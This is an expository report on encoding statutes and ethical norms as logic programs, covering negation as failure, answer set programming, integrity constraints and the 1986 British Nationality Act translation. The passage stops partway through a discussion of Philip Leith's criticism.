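# Representing ethical norms in logic programs, and why they are harder to specify than written law

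## Statutes, ethical norms and logic programs

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have translated parts of statutes into logic programs, which apply the written rules to a person's circumstances and show the steps behind each answer. Other researchers have tried to do the same for ethical norms, such as the norm against deception, so that software acting on people's behalf will follow them. In *A Soft Constraint-Based Framework for Ethical Reasoning*, Hosobe and Satoh (2024) state a common view that legal rules suit logic programming because they have a logical nature, while ethical norms are harder to handle. They give three reasons briefly and do not argue for them. The strength of those reasons depends on how legal and ethical norms differ and on what a logic program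 can express.

### What separates a statute from an ethical norm

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts as a fixed text, whereas an ethical norm is a standard of right conduct that holds without any authority having enacted it. People who disagree about a statute can consult its text, and if they still disagree about a case, a court can decide it. No such text or court exists for people who disagree about whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative. They may appeal to a religion or a philosopher, but only someone who already accepts that authority has to defer to it.

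Professional bodies adopt and publish codes of ethics, but these codes record norms that hold even without them. If a hospital removed the sentence about honesty from its code, a doctor who lied to patients the next day would still be doing wrong, whereas a repealed statute no longer governs what people do afterwards.

The text of a statute is very useful to someone building a computer system. Bench-Capon and Coenen look for an objective foundation for legal knowledge-based systems, and for many applications they find it in the legislation. This holds even where practitioners rarely look at the legislation. People who adjudicate social security claims in the United Kingdom mostly work from other materials, but those materials are ultimately based on the acts. Nobody can point to a comparable foundation for the norm against deception.

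*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), the best-known early translation of a statute, divides law into statutes and case law, which earlier court decisions determine. Case law is closer to ethics in that no single enacted text lays down its rules, but it still has courts to settle disputes. Ethics has no such arbiter, which has led some authors to avoid it. *Rightful Machines*, a thesis on machine ethics, starts from the distinction between law and ethics and proposes that machines resolve conflicts of obligation by a standard of justice. It describes the alternative as a machine that reflects the ethical preferences of one group or another.

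### Norms of status and norms of conduct

Another distinction, between qualification norms and norms of conduct, applies to both law and ethics and matters for programming. *A Principled Approach to Developing LKSs* (legal knowledge systems) follows the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in defining a norm as a statement that something "ought to, ought not to, may or can be done". This definition covers norms with different functions, which Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, divide into the two kinds, following earlier work by Marek Sergot. Qualification norms, or norms of status, define legal properties and relationships, such as who is a citizen. Norms of conduct describe how an ideal agent behaves in given circumstances, such as driving on the left or not deceiving others.

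Norms of status, such as the conditions for citizenship, cannot be violated, since a person who fails to meet them is simply not a citizen. But a person who lies violates a norm of conduct, which still applies. A program that handles conduct therefore has to distinguish what ought to happen from what does happen. If a programmer wrote "a speaker tells the truth" as an ordinary if-then rule, the computer would conclude that every speaker tells the truth, including liars. The usual remedy is to make the rule's conclusion a verdict ("this act is a violation") or a duty ("this agent is obliged to answer"). Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has special operators for this.

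Sergot and colleagues describe substantial amounts of statutory law as basically definitional, so much of it consists of norms of status. This is probably a large part of why early work on representing statutes in logic programs was so promising. The ethical norms that people want machines to follow are mostly norms of conduct. Some of the difficulties that authors attribute to ethics therefore come from representing norms of conduct, and also arise with written law such as a traffic code.

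Two parking bans in Akinkunmi and Babalola illustrate why some norms take more work to encode. A ban on parking between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. needs only a clock. For a ban that runs from when it starts raining until fifteen minutes after it stops, the program must recognise a situation and work out from it when the duty applies. Akinkunmi and Babalola's representation records the agent, the duty, the triggering situation, the time constraint and an identifier for the norm. Without the identifier, a program could report that somebody had failed to do something but not which rule they had broken.

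### How a logic program draws conclusions

The basic rule is the Horn clause, which has one conclusion and any number of conditions. A clause without conditions is a fact. In Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter marks a variable.

```
minor(X) :- age(X, N), N < 18.
age(tom, 16).
```

Anyone whose age is below 18 is a minor, and Tom is 16. Prolog works backwards from a question. Asked whether Tom is a minor, it looks for a rule with a matching conclusion, puts Tom in place of X, and replaces the question with the rule's conditions:

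```
?- minor(tom).
?- age(tom, N), N < 18.
```

The stored fact satisfies the first condition with N = 16, and 16 is less than 18, so the answer is yes. If one rule fails, Prolog goes back and tries the next one with the same conclusion. The chain of rules that succeeded is a proof, which the program can print as an explanation. Such explanations are much of the appeal of logic programming for both law and ethics. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that even verified ethical behaviour does not justify trusting a machine unless it can also explain its decisions.

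Horn clauses alone can only establish that something is the case. With negation as failure, a program can also treat "not P" as true when every attempt to prove P fails.

```
pays(X) :- visitor(X), not member(X).
visitor(ann).
```

Nothing here proves that Ann is a member of the museum, so the program concludes that she pays. (Prolog systems usually write this "not" with another symbol; the word is easier to read.) The inference is only as good as the membership list. It rests on the closed-world assumption, the assumption that whatever is not known to be true is false. People make the same assumption when they read a timetable:

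```
train(leeds, 9).
train(leeds, 11).
```

A traveller who finds these two entries rightly concludes that no train leaves for Leeds at ten, because the railway company undertakes to list every train. A friend's diary that lists only some of the trains would not support the same conclusion.

When the list may be incomplete, a program needs strong negation, a stricter form of "not" written with a minus sign. It holds only when the program can prove that the statement is false.

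```
give_penicillin(X) :- patient(X), not allergic(X).
give_penicillin(X) :- patient(X), -allergic(X).
```

The upper rule prescribes penicillin even if nobody has asked the patient about allergies, while the lower rule requires a record that the patient is not allergic. The rules differ by one word, and a translator who has only the English condition "if the patient is not allergic" must choose between them.

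Answer set programming (ASP) uses rules of the same shape but looks for something else. A Prolog program answers one question at a time, whereas an ASP solver finds the consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that a program allows. There may be several:

```
visit_aunt :- not help_neighbour.
help_neighbour :- not visit_aunt.
```

To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, one first assumes that exactly those statements hold. Any rule with "not P" among its conditions drops out if P is in the set. The assumed set satisfies the "not" conditions in the remaining rules, so one erases them, which leaves a plain Horn program. If that program yields exactly the assumed set, the set is an answer set. If the set contains only the visit to the aunt, the lower rule drops out and the upper one becomes a bare fact, the visit to the aunt, so this is an answer set. By the same steps,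 helping the neighbour is another. Assuming both fails because both rules drop out and nothing follows, and assuming neither fails because both then follow. Prolog, given the same two rules and asked about the aunt, would loop between them forever. As Dyoub and colleagues note, an ASP program coincides with a Prolog program when it has no constraints and no such cycles through negation.

The constraints they mention are integrity constraints, rules without a conclusion. An integrity constraint rules out every answer set in which its conditions hold.

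```
:- visit_aunt, no_car.
no_car.
```

Adding these lines to the program eliminates the answer set with the visit to the aunt and leaves only the one with the neighbour. In Kowalski and Satoh's *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, integrity constraints may express an agent's personal goals, the dictates of an authority or physical limits, and the program has to satisfy all such constraints.

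### Why exceptions need a different kind of reasoning

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises can add conclusions but never remove them. Reasoning with rules that have exceptions is nonmonotonic, because a new fact can make a reasoner withdraw an earlier conclusion. For example, a person who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

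In classical logic, one could write all the exceptions into the rule: a bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, not injured, and so on. The rule is then true but nearly useless, because nobody can apply it to Tweety without first proving every negative condition. Negation as failure removes the need for these proofs. Kowalski and Satoh read "birds can fly" as an approximation to "a bird can fly if it is normal", where the program assumes the bird is normal unless there is evidence to the contrary.

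Their example from the world of conduct concerns table manners. Do not eat with your fingers; if you are served cold asparagus, eat it with your fingers. In standard deontic logic a guest with asparagus on the plate ought both to use and not to use fingers, which is impossible. Most people see no contradiction, because they take the second rule as an exception to the first. A program can do likewise:

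```
no_fingers(F) :- food(F), not exception(F).
exception(F) :- cold_asparagus(F).
```

*Logic programs with exceptions* gives a general method for this step. The programmer writes general rules and exceptions separately, which is closer to how people state them. A transformation then removes the exceptions using negation as failure, so that standard methods can run the program. The museum program works on the same principle, since adding the fact that Ann is a member removes the conclusion that she pays. Dyoub and colleagues report that ethical rules are commonly understood as default rules, which allow exceptions, and they recommend nonmonotonic logic for that reason. Legal rules also allow exceptions, so the need for nonmonotonic reasoning does not distinguish ethics from law.

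### One legal rule and one ethical rule

Two rules invented for this report illustrate the difference between statutes and ethical norms. Under the legal rule, a sale (of kitchen knives, for example) is illegal if the buyer is under 18 and not exempt. Under the ethical rule, an act is wrong if it deceives and is not justified.

```
illegal(S) :- buyer(S, P), under_18(P), not exempt(P).
wrong(A) :- deceives(A), not justified(A).
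```

Both rules have the same form. Each turns a norm of conduct into a test that classifies an act, and each uses negation as failure to express an exception. A computer would run both without reporting an error.

Suppose the knife statute has a schedule that exempts apprentice cooks and army cadets. The programmer adds one clause for each, without having to judge who deserves an exemption. When Tom, who is 16, buys a knife, the program tries both clauses, fails to prove that he is exempt, and concludes that the sale is illegal. If we add the fact that Tom is an apprentice cook, the program can prove that he is exempt and no longer draws that conclusion.

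A program might encode the ethical norm that deception is wrong unless it is justified. If a nurse tells a confused patient that her husband, who died years ago, is on his way, the program classifies the act as wrong, because no clause defines "justified" and every attempt to prove it fails. A programmer who finds this too harsh might add that deception is justified if it spares someone distress, but that clause also excuses a financial adviser who hides a client's losses. The programmer can limit the clause to patients who are unable to take in the truth, but a relative might then decide too readily that a patient is unable. Each repair is the programmer's own moral judgment, and there is no official list of exceptions that anyone could use to check whether the program's list is complete.

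Negation as failure therefore means different things in the two rules. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, Sergot and colleagues justified using it on the British Nationality Act on the grounds that legislation often specifies all the cases in which a term applies, and when it does, anything unlisted can safely be treated as excluded. The schedule of exemptions is complete in this way, like the railway timetable, but the clauses for "justified" are like the friend's diary, and a gap in them shows only that the programmer had not thought of the case.

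Strong negation does not help much. If the ethical rule required proof that the deception was not justified, the nurse would escape, but so would every liar whose case the programmer had not foreseen. One could also let the solver leave the matter open:

```
justified(A) :- deceives(A), not -justified(A).
-justified(A) :- deceives(A), not justified(A).
```

This yields one answer set in which the nurse's act is justified and another in which it is not. Together they accurately reflect the programmer's ignorance, but they don't help the nurse.

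The legal rule has this problem too. Kowalski (1989), in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, points out that a programmer writes only the "if" half of a definition and that negation as failure supplies the "only if" half, whether or not anyone intended it. The knife program will treat an adult's purchase of a stolen knife as legal, because it contains no other rule that makes a sale illegal. With the legal rule, though, the programmer can fix this by finding the statute on stolen goods and adding it.

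### Specification, representation and conflict

Hosobe and Satoh give three reasons why ethical norms are difficult, which can be compared with this pair. The first is that laws specify legal rules explicitly, while nothing does so for ethical norms. The missing definition of "justified" is an example of this difficulty of specification.

Ethical norms remain hard to specify even when they are written down as a code. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, wanted a customer-service chatbot to follow its company's code. They found that such codes require honesty, empathy and confidentiality but lack intermediate rules to connect those words to a particular reply. They could specify at the outset that an incorrect answer is unethical, but beyond that they thought it impossible for experts to define rules that cover every situation. The rules people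 do supply also tend to be incomplete. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (2022) assumes that a stakeholder who states a rule of behaviour for a machine does not thereby rule out exceptions, and its algorithm corrects one stakeholder's rules with exceptions raised by another.

Statutes also contain undefined terms. The British Nationality Act refers to "good character", and according to COHUBICOL the program dealt with such terms by asking the user. A programmer could treat "justified" in the same way. But good character is only one of many conditions in the Act, so the program still does useful work on the others. In the rule about deception, the user would have to decide both whether the act deceives and whether it is justified, which would leave nothing for the program to do.

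For Hosobe and Satoh, a more essential problem is that it is unclear how to represent and evaluate ethical norms. Even an if-then rule may not suit them. The rule about deception returns a yes or a no, while people commonly judge one lie to be worse than another. In Hosobe and Satoh's framework, a norm ranks the available options. For instance, the norm of using as little personal data as possible ranks one dataset above another and forbids neither. Ordinary wording also omits details that a program needs. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) gives the example "It is obligatory to leave the building", which does not specify who must leave, though readers understand that it means the people inside. Similarly, the norm against deception does not specify whether it protects a burglar who asks where the silver is.

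Hosobe and Satoh use "evaluation" mainly to mean scoring options against a norm, but the finished program also needs checking. A lawyer can compare the knife rule with the act clause by clause and try it on decided cases. A tester of the other rule has only people's judgments, which differ. There is no firmer theoretical standard, since Dyoub and colleagues find no widely acceptable model of moral judgment to rely on.

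Their remaining reason is that many kinds of ethical norm apply at once and may conflict. Suppose the program also holds that disclosing a patient's secret is wrong. An employer asks a doctor whether an employee is ill, and any refusal to answer would give the illness away. The doctor can deceive or disclose. If both norms are integrity constraints, the program looks like this:

```
deceive :- not disclose.
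disclose :- not deceive.
:- deceive.
:- disclose.
```

It has no answer set. The solver reports that nothing is permissible, and the doctor still has to do something.

Some conflicts between norms can be detected from the rules alone. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) distinguishes norms that concern the same behaviour, norms where one behaviour includes the other (help your sister, but do not help her cook), and norms whose behaviours partly overlap. The conflict between the doctor's two norms is harder to detect in advance, because deceiving and disclosing are separate acts and the norms conflict only when the employer asks the question.

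Statutes also conflict, but lawyers have conventions for dealing with it. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* cites the principle that a special law overrides a general one, which is also why the asparagus rule overrides the rule about fingers. Neither of the doctor's norms is a special case of the other, so the principle doesn't resolve their conflict. A legislature or a court could rank the two. A programmer can rank them with weak constraints, which Hatschka (2022) uses to encode systems of norms in *Representing normative reasoning in answer set programming*. The solver may violate a weak constraint at a stated penalty. It picks the violation with the lower penalty, but someone must first decide the penalties for lying and for revealing a secret.

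## A statute written as a logic program, 1957 to 1986

Lawyers proposed writing law in logical form well before software could run it. In *Symbolic Logic*, Layman Allen (1957) argued that much litigation over statutes, contracts and wills arises because the drafter was accidentally ambiguous. He devised a layout that makes drafters notice what they are leaving open. The drafter splits a sentence into small propositions and joins them with six connectives: "if", "if and only if", "and", "not", and two kinds of "or", one of which means "but not both". Conditions go above a horizontal line and the consequence below it.

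In one English case that Allen discusses, a gift in a will failed because of the word "or". A man had left money to "charitable or benevolent" objects. The House of Lords read the "or" as offering a real alternative, so the executors could have chosen an object that was benevolent but not charitable. English law did not let a testator delegate that choice.

The word "if" is similarly ambiguous. Under section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American statute, a seller may rescind a sale if the goods are still undelivered, the buyer has defaulted in one of several ways, and the seller gives notice. The wording leaves it unclear whether a seller who gives no notice could still rescind on some other basis. The other two conditions raise the same doubt, so Allen counts 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible readings. He accepted deliberate vagueness, so a drafter could still use an ordinary "or" or "if" to leave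 a point open.

Allen's layout was for human readers, but by the early 1980s Prolog could run rules of this kind. Hustler (1982), in *Programming Law in Logic*, described a prototype legal consultant covering part of the law of battery, the wrong of unlawful physical contact. Sergot and colleagues, at Imperial College London, chose to formalize an enacted text instead, the British Nationality Act 1981. The act was controversial because it introduced several new classes of citizenship, and they hoped a formal version might clarify some of the dispute. It was also convenient to work with because it was fairly self-contained and, when they began in the summer of 1983, there was no case law on it yet.

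### Translating section 1(1)

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is (a) a British citizen or (b) settled in the country. "After commencement" means on or after the day the act took effect, 1 January 1983. Sergot and colleagues wrote their rules in a stylised English that their Prolog system could read. In the notation used so far, their first attempt at part (a) looks like this:

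```
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, D), after_commencement(D),
    parent(Z, X), citizen_on(Z, D).
```

D is the date of birth, so the last condition tests whether the parent was a citizen on that day. The program also needs to know what a parent is, which the translator supplies from common knowledge:

```
parent(Z, X) :- mother(Z, X).
parent(Z, X) :- father(Z, X).
```

A separate rule for part (b) would repeat everything except the final condition. It is neater to give the test on the parents a name of its own and let the main rule refer to it:

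```
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, D), after_commencement(D),
    qualifying_parent(X, D).
qualifying_parent(X, D) :- parent(Z, X), citizen_on(Z, D).
qualifying_parent(X, D) :- parent(Z, X), settled_on(Z, D).
```

The program turns the "or" between (a) and (b) into two rules with the same conclusion, but it still follows the layout of the subsection fairly closely. Sergot and colleagues cared about this resemblance because it makes errors easier to spot and the program easier to update when Parliament amends the act.

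They worked from the top down. For example, they could translate the definition of "settled" in section 50 later, and until then the system prompted its user to say whether somebody was settled. They therefore did not have to decide at the outset which terms needed a definition and which, such as "newborn infant", they could leave undefined.

### What later sections changed

Section 1(3) shows that the rule for section 1(1) is incomplete. A child born in the country who is not a citizen under subsection (1) or (2) can register as one if, while the child is still a minor, a parent becomes a citizen or settles there and somebody applies. To use this provision, a program must record which subsection made a person a citizen. It must also attach dates to its conclusions. The first version tests whether a parent was a citizen on a particular day but concludes only that someone is a citizen, without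 a date, so it cannot use its conclusion about a parent to decide whether the child is a citizen.

Sergot and colleagues therefore changed the conclusion to record both the date and the section, and added a rule that connects acquiring citizenship with having it:

```
acquires(X, D, s1_1) :-
    born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, D), after_commencement(D),
    qualifying_parent(X, D).
citizen(X, D, S) :-
    alive(X, D), acquires(X, D1, S), on_or_after(D, D1),
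    not ceased_between(X, D1, D).
```

To write the first of these, they had to assume that a person who qualifies under section 1(1) becomes a citizen at birth. That is surely right, but the act doesn't state it.

The concept of a parent was harder to formalize. Section 48 covers children born after a parent's death, which required only a few extra rules for `qualifying_parent`. Section 50 makes a woman the mother of all her children but a man the father only of his legitimate ones, which required another small adjustment. But under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents later marry, so a man can legally become the father some time after the child's birth. "Z is a parent of X" therefore had to become "Z is a parent of X on date D", and every rule with a parent among its conditions had to change with it.

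By then there were hundreds of rules. Whether a new section required a small addition or a major rebuild was largely luck, they report, because it depended on whether they had picked a convenient predicate at the start.

Programmers usually regard this sort of trial and error as bad practice. Sergot and colleagues reply that translating a statute is closer to choosing the axioms of a mathematical theory than to writing a program. One can prove rigorously that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are the right ones. This seems a fair defence, but it means that even with an enacted text to hand, only a careful reader can tell whether the rules match it.

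A printed consultation shows how the revised rules worked together, though it leaves out the complications about posthumous and illegitimate children. The system ran inside APES, an extension of Prolog that prompts the user for facts it needs and explains its reasoning on request. The user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The system establishes that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and was alive on the date in question, then prompts the user to identify his father. At this point the user can type "why" to see the chain of rules that led to the question.

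Peter's father, William, was born in 1952, too early for section 1(1), so the system tries other routes for him. He was neither abandoned as an infant nor adopted, but on 31 December 1982 he was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies, the main status under the previous law, and had the right to live in the UK. That makes him a British citizen from the following day and gives Peter a qualifying parent. After checking that Peter has neither renounced nor lost his citizenship, the system confirms that he is a citizen under section 1(1). It does not need to ask about Peter's mother. If the user types "how", it prints the proof.

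### Exceptions and the closed list

William's route is section 11, which decided who became a citizen on the day the act took effect. Section 11(1) is a general rule "subject to subsection (2)", and subsection (2) excludes certain people unless a further condition holds. In outline, with `p` and `q` standing for the details of subsection (2):

```
acquires(X, D, s11_1) :-
    commencement(D), day_before(D0, D),
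    uk_colonies_citizen(X, D0), right_of_abode(X, D0),
    not barred_by_11_2(X).
barred_by_11_2(X) :- p(X), not q(X).
```

Negation as failure handles both the exception and the exception to the exception. Sergot and colleagues found it adequate in most places where the act uses a negative. They were less sure about the closed-world assumption behind it, because finding every legal provision that might bear on a case is notoriously difficult. If there were another way to become British outside the act, the program would wrongly classify people who had used it as not British. Avoiding the assumption would have required a theorem prover that could reason with ordinary negation, which would have been much slower.

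For citizenship itself, the drafters had largely removed this worry. Kowalski points to section 37(4), under which nobody can hold the status of a Commonwealth citizen or a British subject after commencement "otherwise than under this Act". Parliament had in effect declared that the Act listed every way to hold either status. Kowalski suggests making this a general practice. Someone would declare which terms the program defines completely, and the program would use negation as failure only on those terms. This is Allen's distinction between "if" and "if and only if", and the programmer would have to settle it before the program could conclude anything from a failed proof.

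### The abandoned infant

Section 1(2) concerns a newborn infant found abandoned in the United Kingdom. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats the infant as born in the country after commencement to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. The obvious translation gives citizenship to a foundling if the program cannot prove that the parents were unqualified:

```
acquires(X, D, s1_2) :-
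    found_abandoned(X, D), after_commencement(D),
    not born_abroad_or_earlier(X),
    not unqualified_parents(X).
```

The difficulty is in defining `unqualified_parents`. It is itself a negative idea, and a programmer might reach for negation as failure again:

```
unqualified_parents(X) :- not qualifying_parent_at_birth(X).
```

Usually nobody knows who the parents are. The program then cannot prove that the infant has a qualifying parent, so it treats the parents as unqualified. The last condition of the main rule fails, and the infant is not a citizen. Sergot and colleagues observe that this is the opposite of what the act was meant to do. Showing the contrary requires proving that the parents did not qualify, which calls for strong negation. Their version of Prolog allowed no negative conclusions, so no rule could prove this.

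They got round this by replacing negatives with positive opposites. "Not born in the United Kingdom" became "born outside the United Kingdom", and "not born after commencement" became "born before commencement". For the parents they wrote a rule along these lines:

```
unqualified_parents(X) :-
    father(F, X), mother(M, X),
    unqualified(F, X), unqualified(M, X).
```

If either parent is unknown, the program cannot prove this, and the infant is a citizen. The rule relies on everyone having exactly one father and one mother, another piece of common knowledge from outside the act.

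The remaining condition, `unqualified`, was harder because proving that a man was not a British citizen on a given day meant ruling out every route to citizenship in the act, and there were too many to write down. Sergot and colleagues had the user supply the answer instead. The system prompts for it only when both parents are known and everything else about the infant is settled, and the user can run a separate consultation about each parent to help answer it. They call the solution not entirely satisfactory, though reasonable for most practical purposes.

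Working through the section also exposed an apparent gap in the statute. Suppose an infant becomes a British citizen because nobody knows the parents, and years later they turn out to have been two tourists. The program is nonmonotonic, so it withdraws its conclusion that the person is a citizen. The act has no provision for such a case, and the drafters do not seem to have thought of it. Only Parliament or a court can decide whether the person should lose a citizenship they may have lived with for years.

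### What would have happened, and what a minister may decide

The act often relies on what would have been the case. One clause applies both to people who became citizens by descent and to people who would have done so if they had not first died or renounced their status. Philosophers find such counterfactual conditions hard to analyse because it is unclear what else to imagine differently, such as whether a man who died in 1980 would have emigrated if he had lived.

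Sergot and colleagues think the drafters meant nothing so open-ended and used the phrase to avoid writing out a long list of conditions that differed only slightly from a list elsewhere in the act. Their program therefore spells out the list, with one set of rules for people alive at commencement and another for people who had died but otherwise met the conditions. Writing it out was extremely tedious and added many rules. Alternatively, they say, a program could temporarily delete the fact of the man's death, draw its conclusions and then restore the fact, but the rules would no longer be a purely logical statement of the law. It could also reason explicitly about what follows from different sets of facts. This is logically sound, and other researchers had already implemented it in Prolog. With either approach, somebody must first work out what the drafter meant, which Sergot and colleagues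 regard as the main difficulty.

Discretion looked difficult but turned out to be easy to write down. Under section 3(4) the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, may in special circumstances treat a limit of twelve months as if it were six years. Two rules are enough:

```
in_time(A) :- months_taken(A, M), M =< 12.
in_time(A) :- months_taken(A, M), M =< 72, minister_allows(A).
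```

The program needs only the minister's decision as an input, and does not predict that decision or judge whether it is a good one. It does not define `minister_allows`, just as the rule about deception does not define "justified", but the law names a person who has the authority to decide whether `minister_allows` is true.

### Good character

The act refers to "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them, and the program had no official decision on whether they applied. Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest treatment, which was to assume that such a term applies and attach the assumption to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They considered adding rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases, such as one that reduced good character to something more concrete, but these would not have covered every case,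 and they left the idea for later work.

COHUBICOL describes the program as leaving vague terms such as "good character" to the user, and objects that only a court or tribunal can decide authoritatively what they mean. An applicant who considers himself of good character may get an unconditional yes from the program and then a refusal from the authorities. The objection has less force against a conditional answer, which shows that the question is still open. The vague terms also appear only at the lowest level of detail in the act, below concrete matters such as dates and places of birth, and Peter's consultation ends without reaching one.

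### How much ran, and why the work went quickly

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The complete translation had about 500 rules. It was too large for the microcomputers then available, but by December 1983 the group had a self-contained part, about 150 rules on acquiring British citizenship, running on a machine with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues estimated that 512 kilobytes would hold the whole act, but when they published in 1986 they had not moved the program to a larger machine.

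They tested the program on only a limited number of real and hypothetical people, and did not report how often it was right. They never meant to develop it into a working service. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large part of a statute can be written as a logic program, but it provides little evidence about how reliably the program would decide real cases.

Most of the untranslated pages dealt with amendments to other acts, repeals, offences and the proceedings for them, and decisions at the minister's discretion. Sadri mostly translated definitions of who has which status, not the provisions on offences, which are breaches of norms of conduct.

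Sergot and colleagues explain why the work was easy by comparing it with building an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist such as a doctor. The builder of an expert system must begin with knowledge elicitation, which means getting unwritten knowledge out of people so that it can be written as rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and Pamela McCorduck had called this the "critical bottleneck" of the field. Working from legislation almost entirely avoids this problem, because the provisions are written down, and where they are not, there are records of earlier decisions. Sergot and colleagues still faced problems of representation, such as the foundling and the dated parents, but they considered these much less severe. They also thought they had built a more substantial application than they could have if they had first needed to extract the rules from experts.

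A student was able to do most of the work in two months without a lawyer, which supports this explanation. But Sadri and her colleagues had to add facts that the text did not state, that citizenship under section 1(1) begins at birth and that everyone has one father and one mother. They also had to judge what the drafters meant by their counterfactuals. These additions were uncontroversial, and a reader could check each against the rest of the act, whereas someone translating the norm against deception has no such text to add to or check against.

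Sergot and colleagues chose this act because it lacked many of the complications that make legal reasoning hard. They aimed only to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases, and they state that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning. Critics including Philip Leith soon questioned whether even mechanical application was possible without interpreting the law.

The group hoped the method would have uses beyond deciding questions of British nationality. In January 1984 they showed the program to Home Office officials who had helped to draft the act, and the two groups discussed using such programs during drafting to test a law's consequences before it came into force. The group also thought the method could be applied to rules with no legal authority, such as an airline's refund policy. Students and colleagues at Imperial College later formalised part of the Immigration Act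 1971, rules on government grants to industry and a company's pension regulations. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, reports that most of the projects that followed were European, and mentions Esplex, which was developed in Florence.

### Prohibitions as integrity constraints

Three years after the main paper, Kowalski returned to the negative sentences in the act, some of which are prohibitions. Two subsections of section 40 describe situations in which the Secretary of State may take away a person's citizenship. Subsection (5) adds that the Secretary of State "shall not deprive" a person of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen.

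A programmer could try to write subsection (5) as an ordinary rule:

```
satisfied(P) :- deprived(P).
```

Given that the minister had deprived someone of citizenship, the program would infer that the minister was satisfied about the public good. Kowalski points out that this does not constrain the minister. It is the same mistake as concluding that every speaker tells the truth. Adding a flat denial to the other rules does not help, because the program could then derive both that the minister may deprive someone of citizenship and that the minister may not.

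Kowalski's solution is to treat the prohibition as an integrity constraint:

```
may_deprive(P) :- grounds(P).
:- may_deprive(P), not satisfied(P).
```

If there are grounds for depriving someone but the minister is not satisfied, the two lines clash. Something has to give way, and in principle it could be either the permission or the minister's opinion. The wording of the section settles which. The permissions are "subject to the provisions of this section", so the program should withhold the permission. A programmer can build this into the rule and drop the constraint:

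```
may_deprive(P) :- grounds(P), satisfied(P).
```

This version is an ordinary logic program and runs easily. The version with a separate constraint is closer to how the statute is written, and Kowalski compares it to a specification.

The version that keeps the constraint handles disobedience better than the compact rule. Kowalski reads "shall not deprive" as the opposite of "may deprive", but he also describes a violation as the minister actually depriving a person without being satisfied. The compact rule covers only when the minister has permission, so a program using it cannot detect that the minister acted without permission. This may be tolerable for official powers, because a court can set aside an order that the minister had no power to make. It is less tolerable for a ban on lying, because a lie can't be undone that way. To detect a lie, a program has to keep the constraint and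 compare it with a record of what people did.

Some of the act's negative sentences are hard to treat compactly for other reasons. Under section 50(5), a person who is in the country in breach of the immigration laws does not count as "ordinarily resident" there. The act does not fully define "ordinarily resident", and the program takes the answer from the user, so the programmer has no rule to add the condition to. Kowalski calls this an exception without any rules. The programmer can instead add the condition everywhere the term is used, but it is easy to miss a place in a long statute.

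Section 44 is harder still to represent. Under one subsection, the Secretary of State need not give reasons for certain decisions, and under another, nothing in the section affects the jurisdiction of the courts. The other rules mention neither giving reasons nor the jurisdiction of the courts, so there is nothing to attach a condition to. Kowalski takes such provisions as a reason to let logic programs contain explicit integrity constraints. He thinks prohibitions in general can be regarded as such constraints, but leaves open whether obligations can be too.

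## What written law still leaves open, since 1986

The nationality program handled dates, births and marriages well, but left the user to judge terms such as "good character". Words that seem concrete cause similar trouble. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used "open texture" for uncertainty about which borderline cases a general term covers. His example was a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a child's electric car may or may not be.

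A programmer might start with the clear cases:

```
forbidden(X) :- enters_park(X), vehicle(X).
vehicle(X) :- car(X).
vehicle(X) :- lorry(X).
```

If a user asks whether the electric toy car is forbidden, the program returns no, because nobody has written a clause about toy cars. It treats every doubtful case as permitted, although no official has decided any of them. The programmer could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, but that would keep out electric wheelchairs. A more careful definition would need further general terms, which would also be unclear in some cases.

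Hart thought rule-makers cannot avoid leaving some questions open, because they cannot foresee every case and so have not settled what they want in the ones they missed. The people who wrote the park rule wanted quiet and were willing to exclude cars to get it, but they never considered whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children in toy cars. Someone has to decide that when the first toy car arrives, and the decision is a value judgment, much like deciding whether a deception is justified. But the law gives a court the authority to decide, and a programmer can then add the court's answer as a clause.

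Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, doubted that a rule's words settle even the clear cases. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military lorry on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The lorry is a vehicle by any definition, but the rule was probably not meant to keep it out. If Fuller is right, a programmer may have to consider a rule's purpose even where its words seem plain.

### Leith's criticism and the replies

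Philip Leith made a broader objection in his 1986 paper *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. He had trained in computer science and then joined a law school whose legal theorists shared his doubts about Hart. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) recalls that his doctoral examiners had told him to cover logic programming more fully, after he had dismissed it in a page or two. The resulting paper attacked the Imperial College group so fiercely that *The Guardian* discussed it and the journal that printed it distanced itself.

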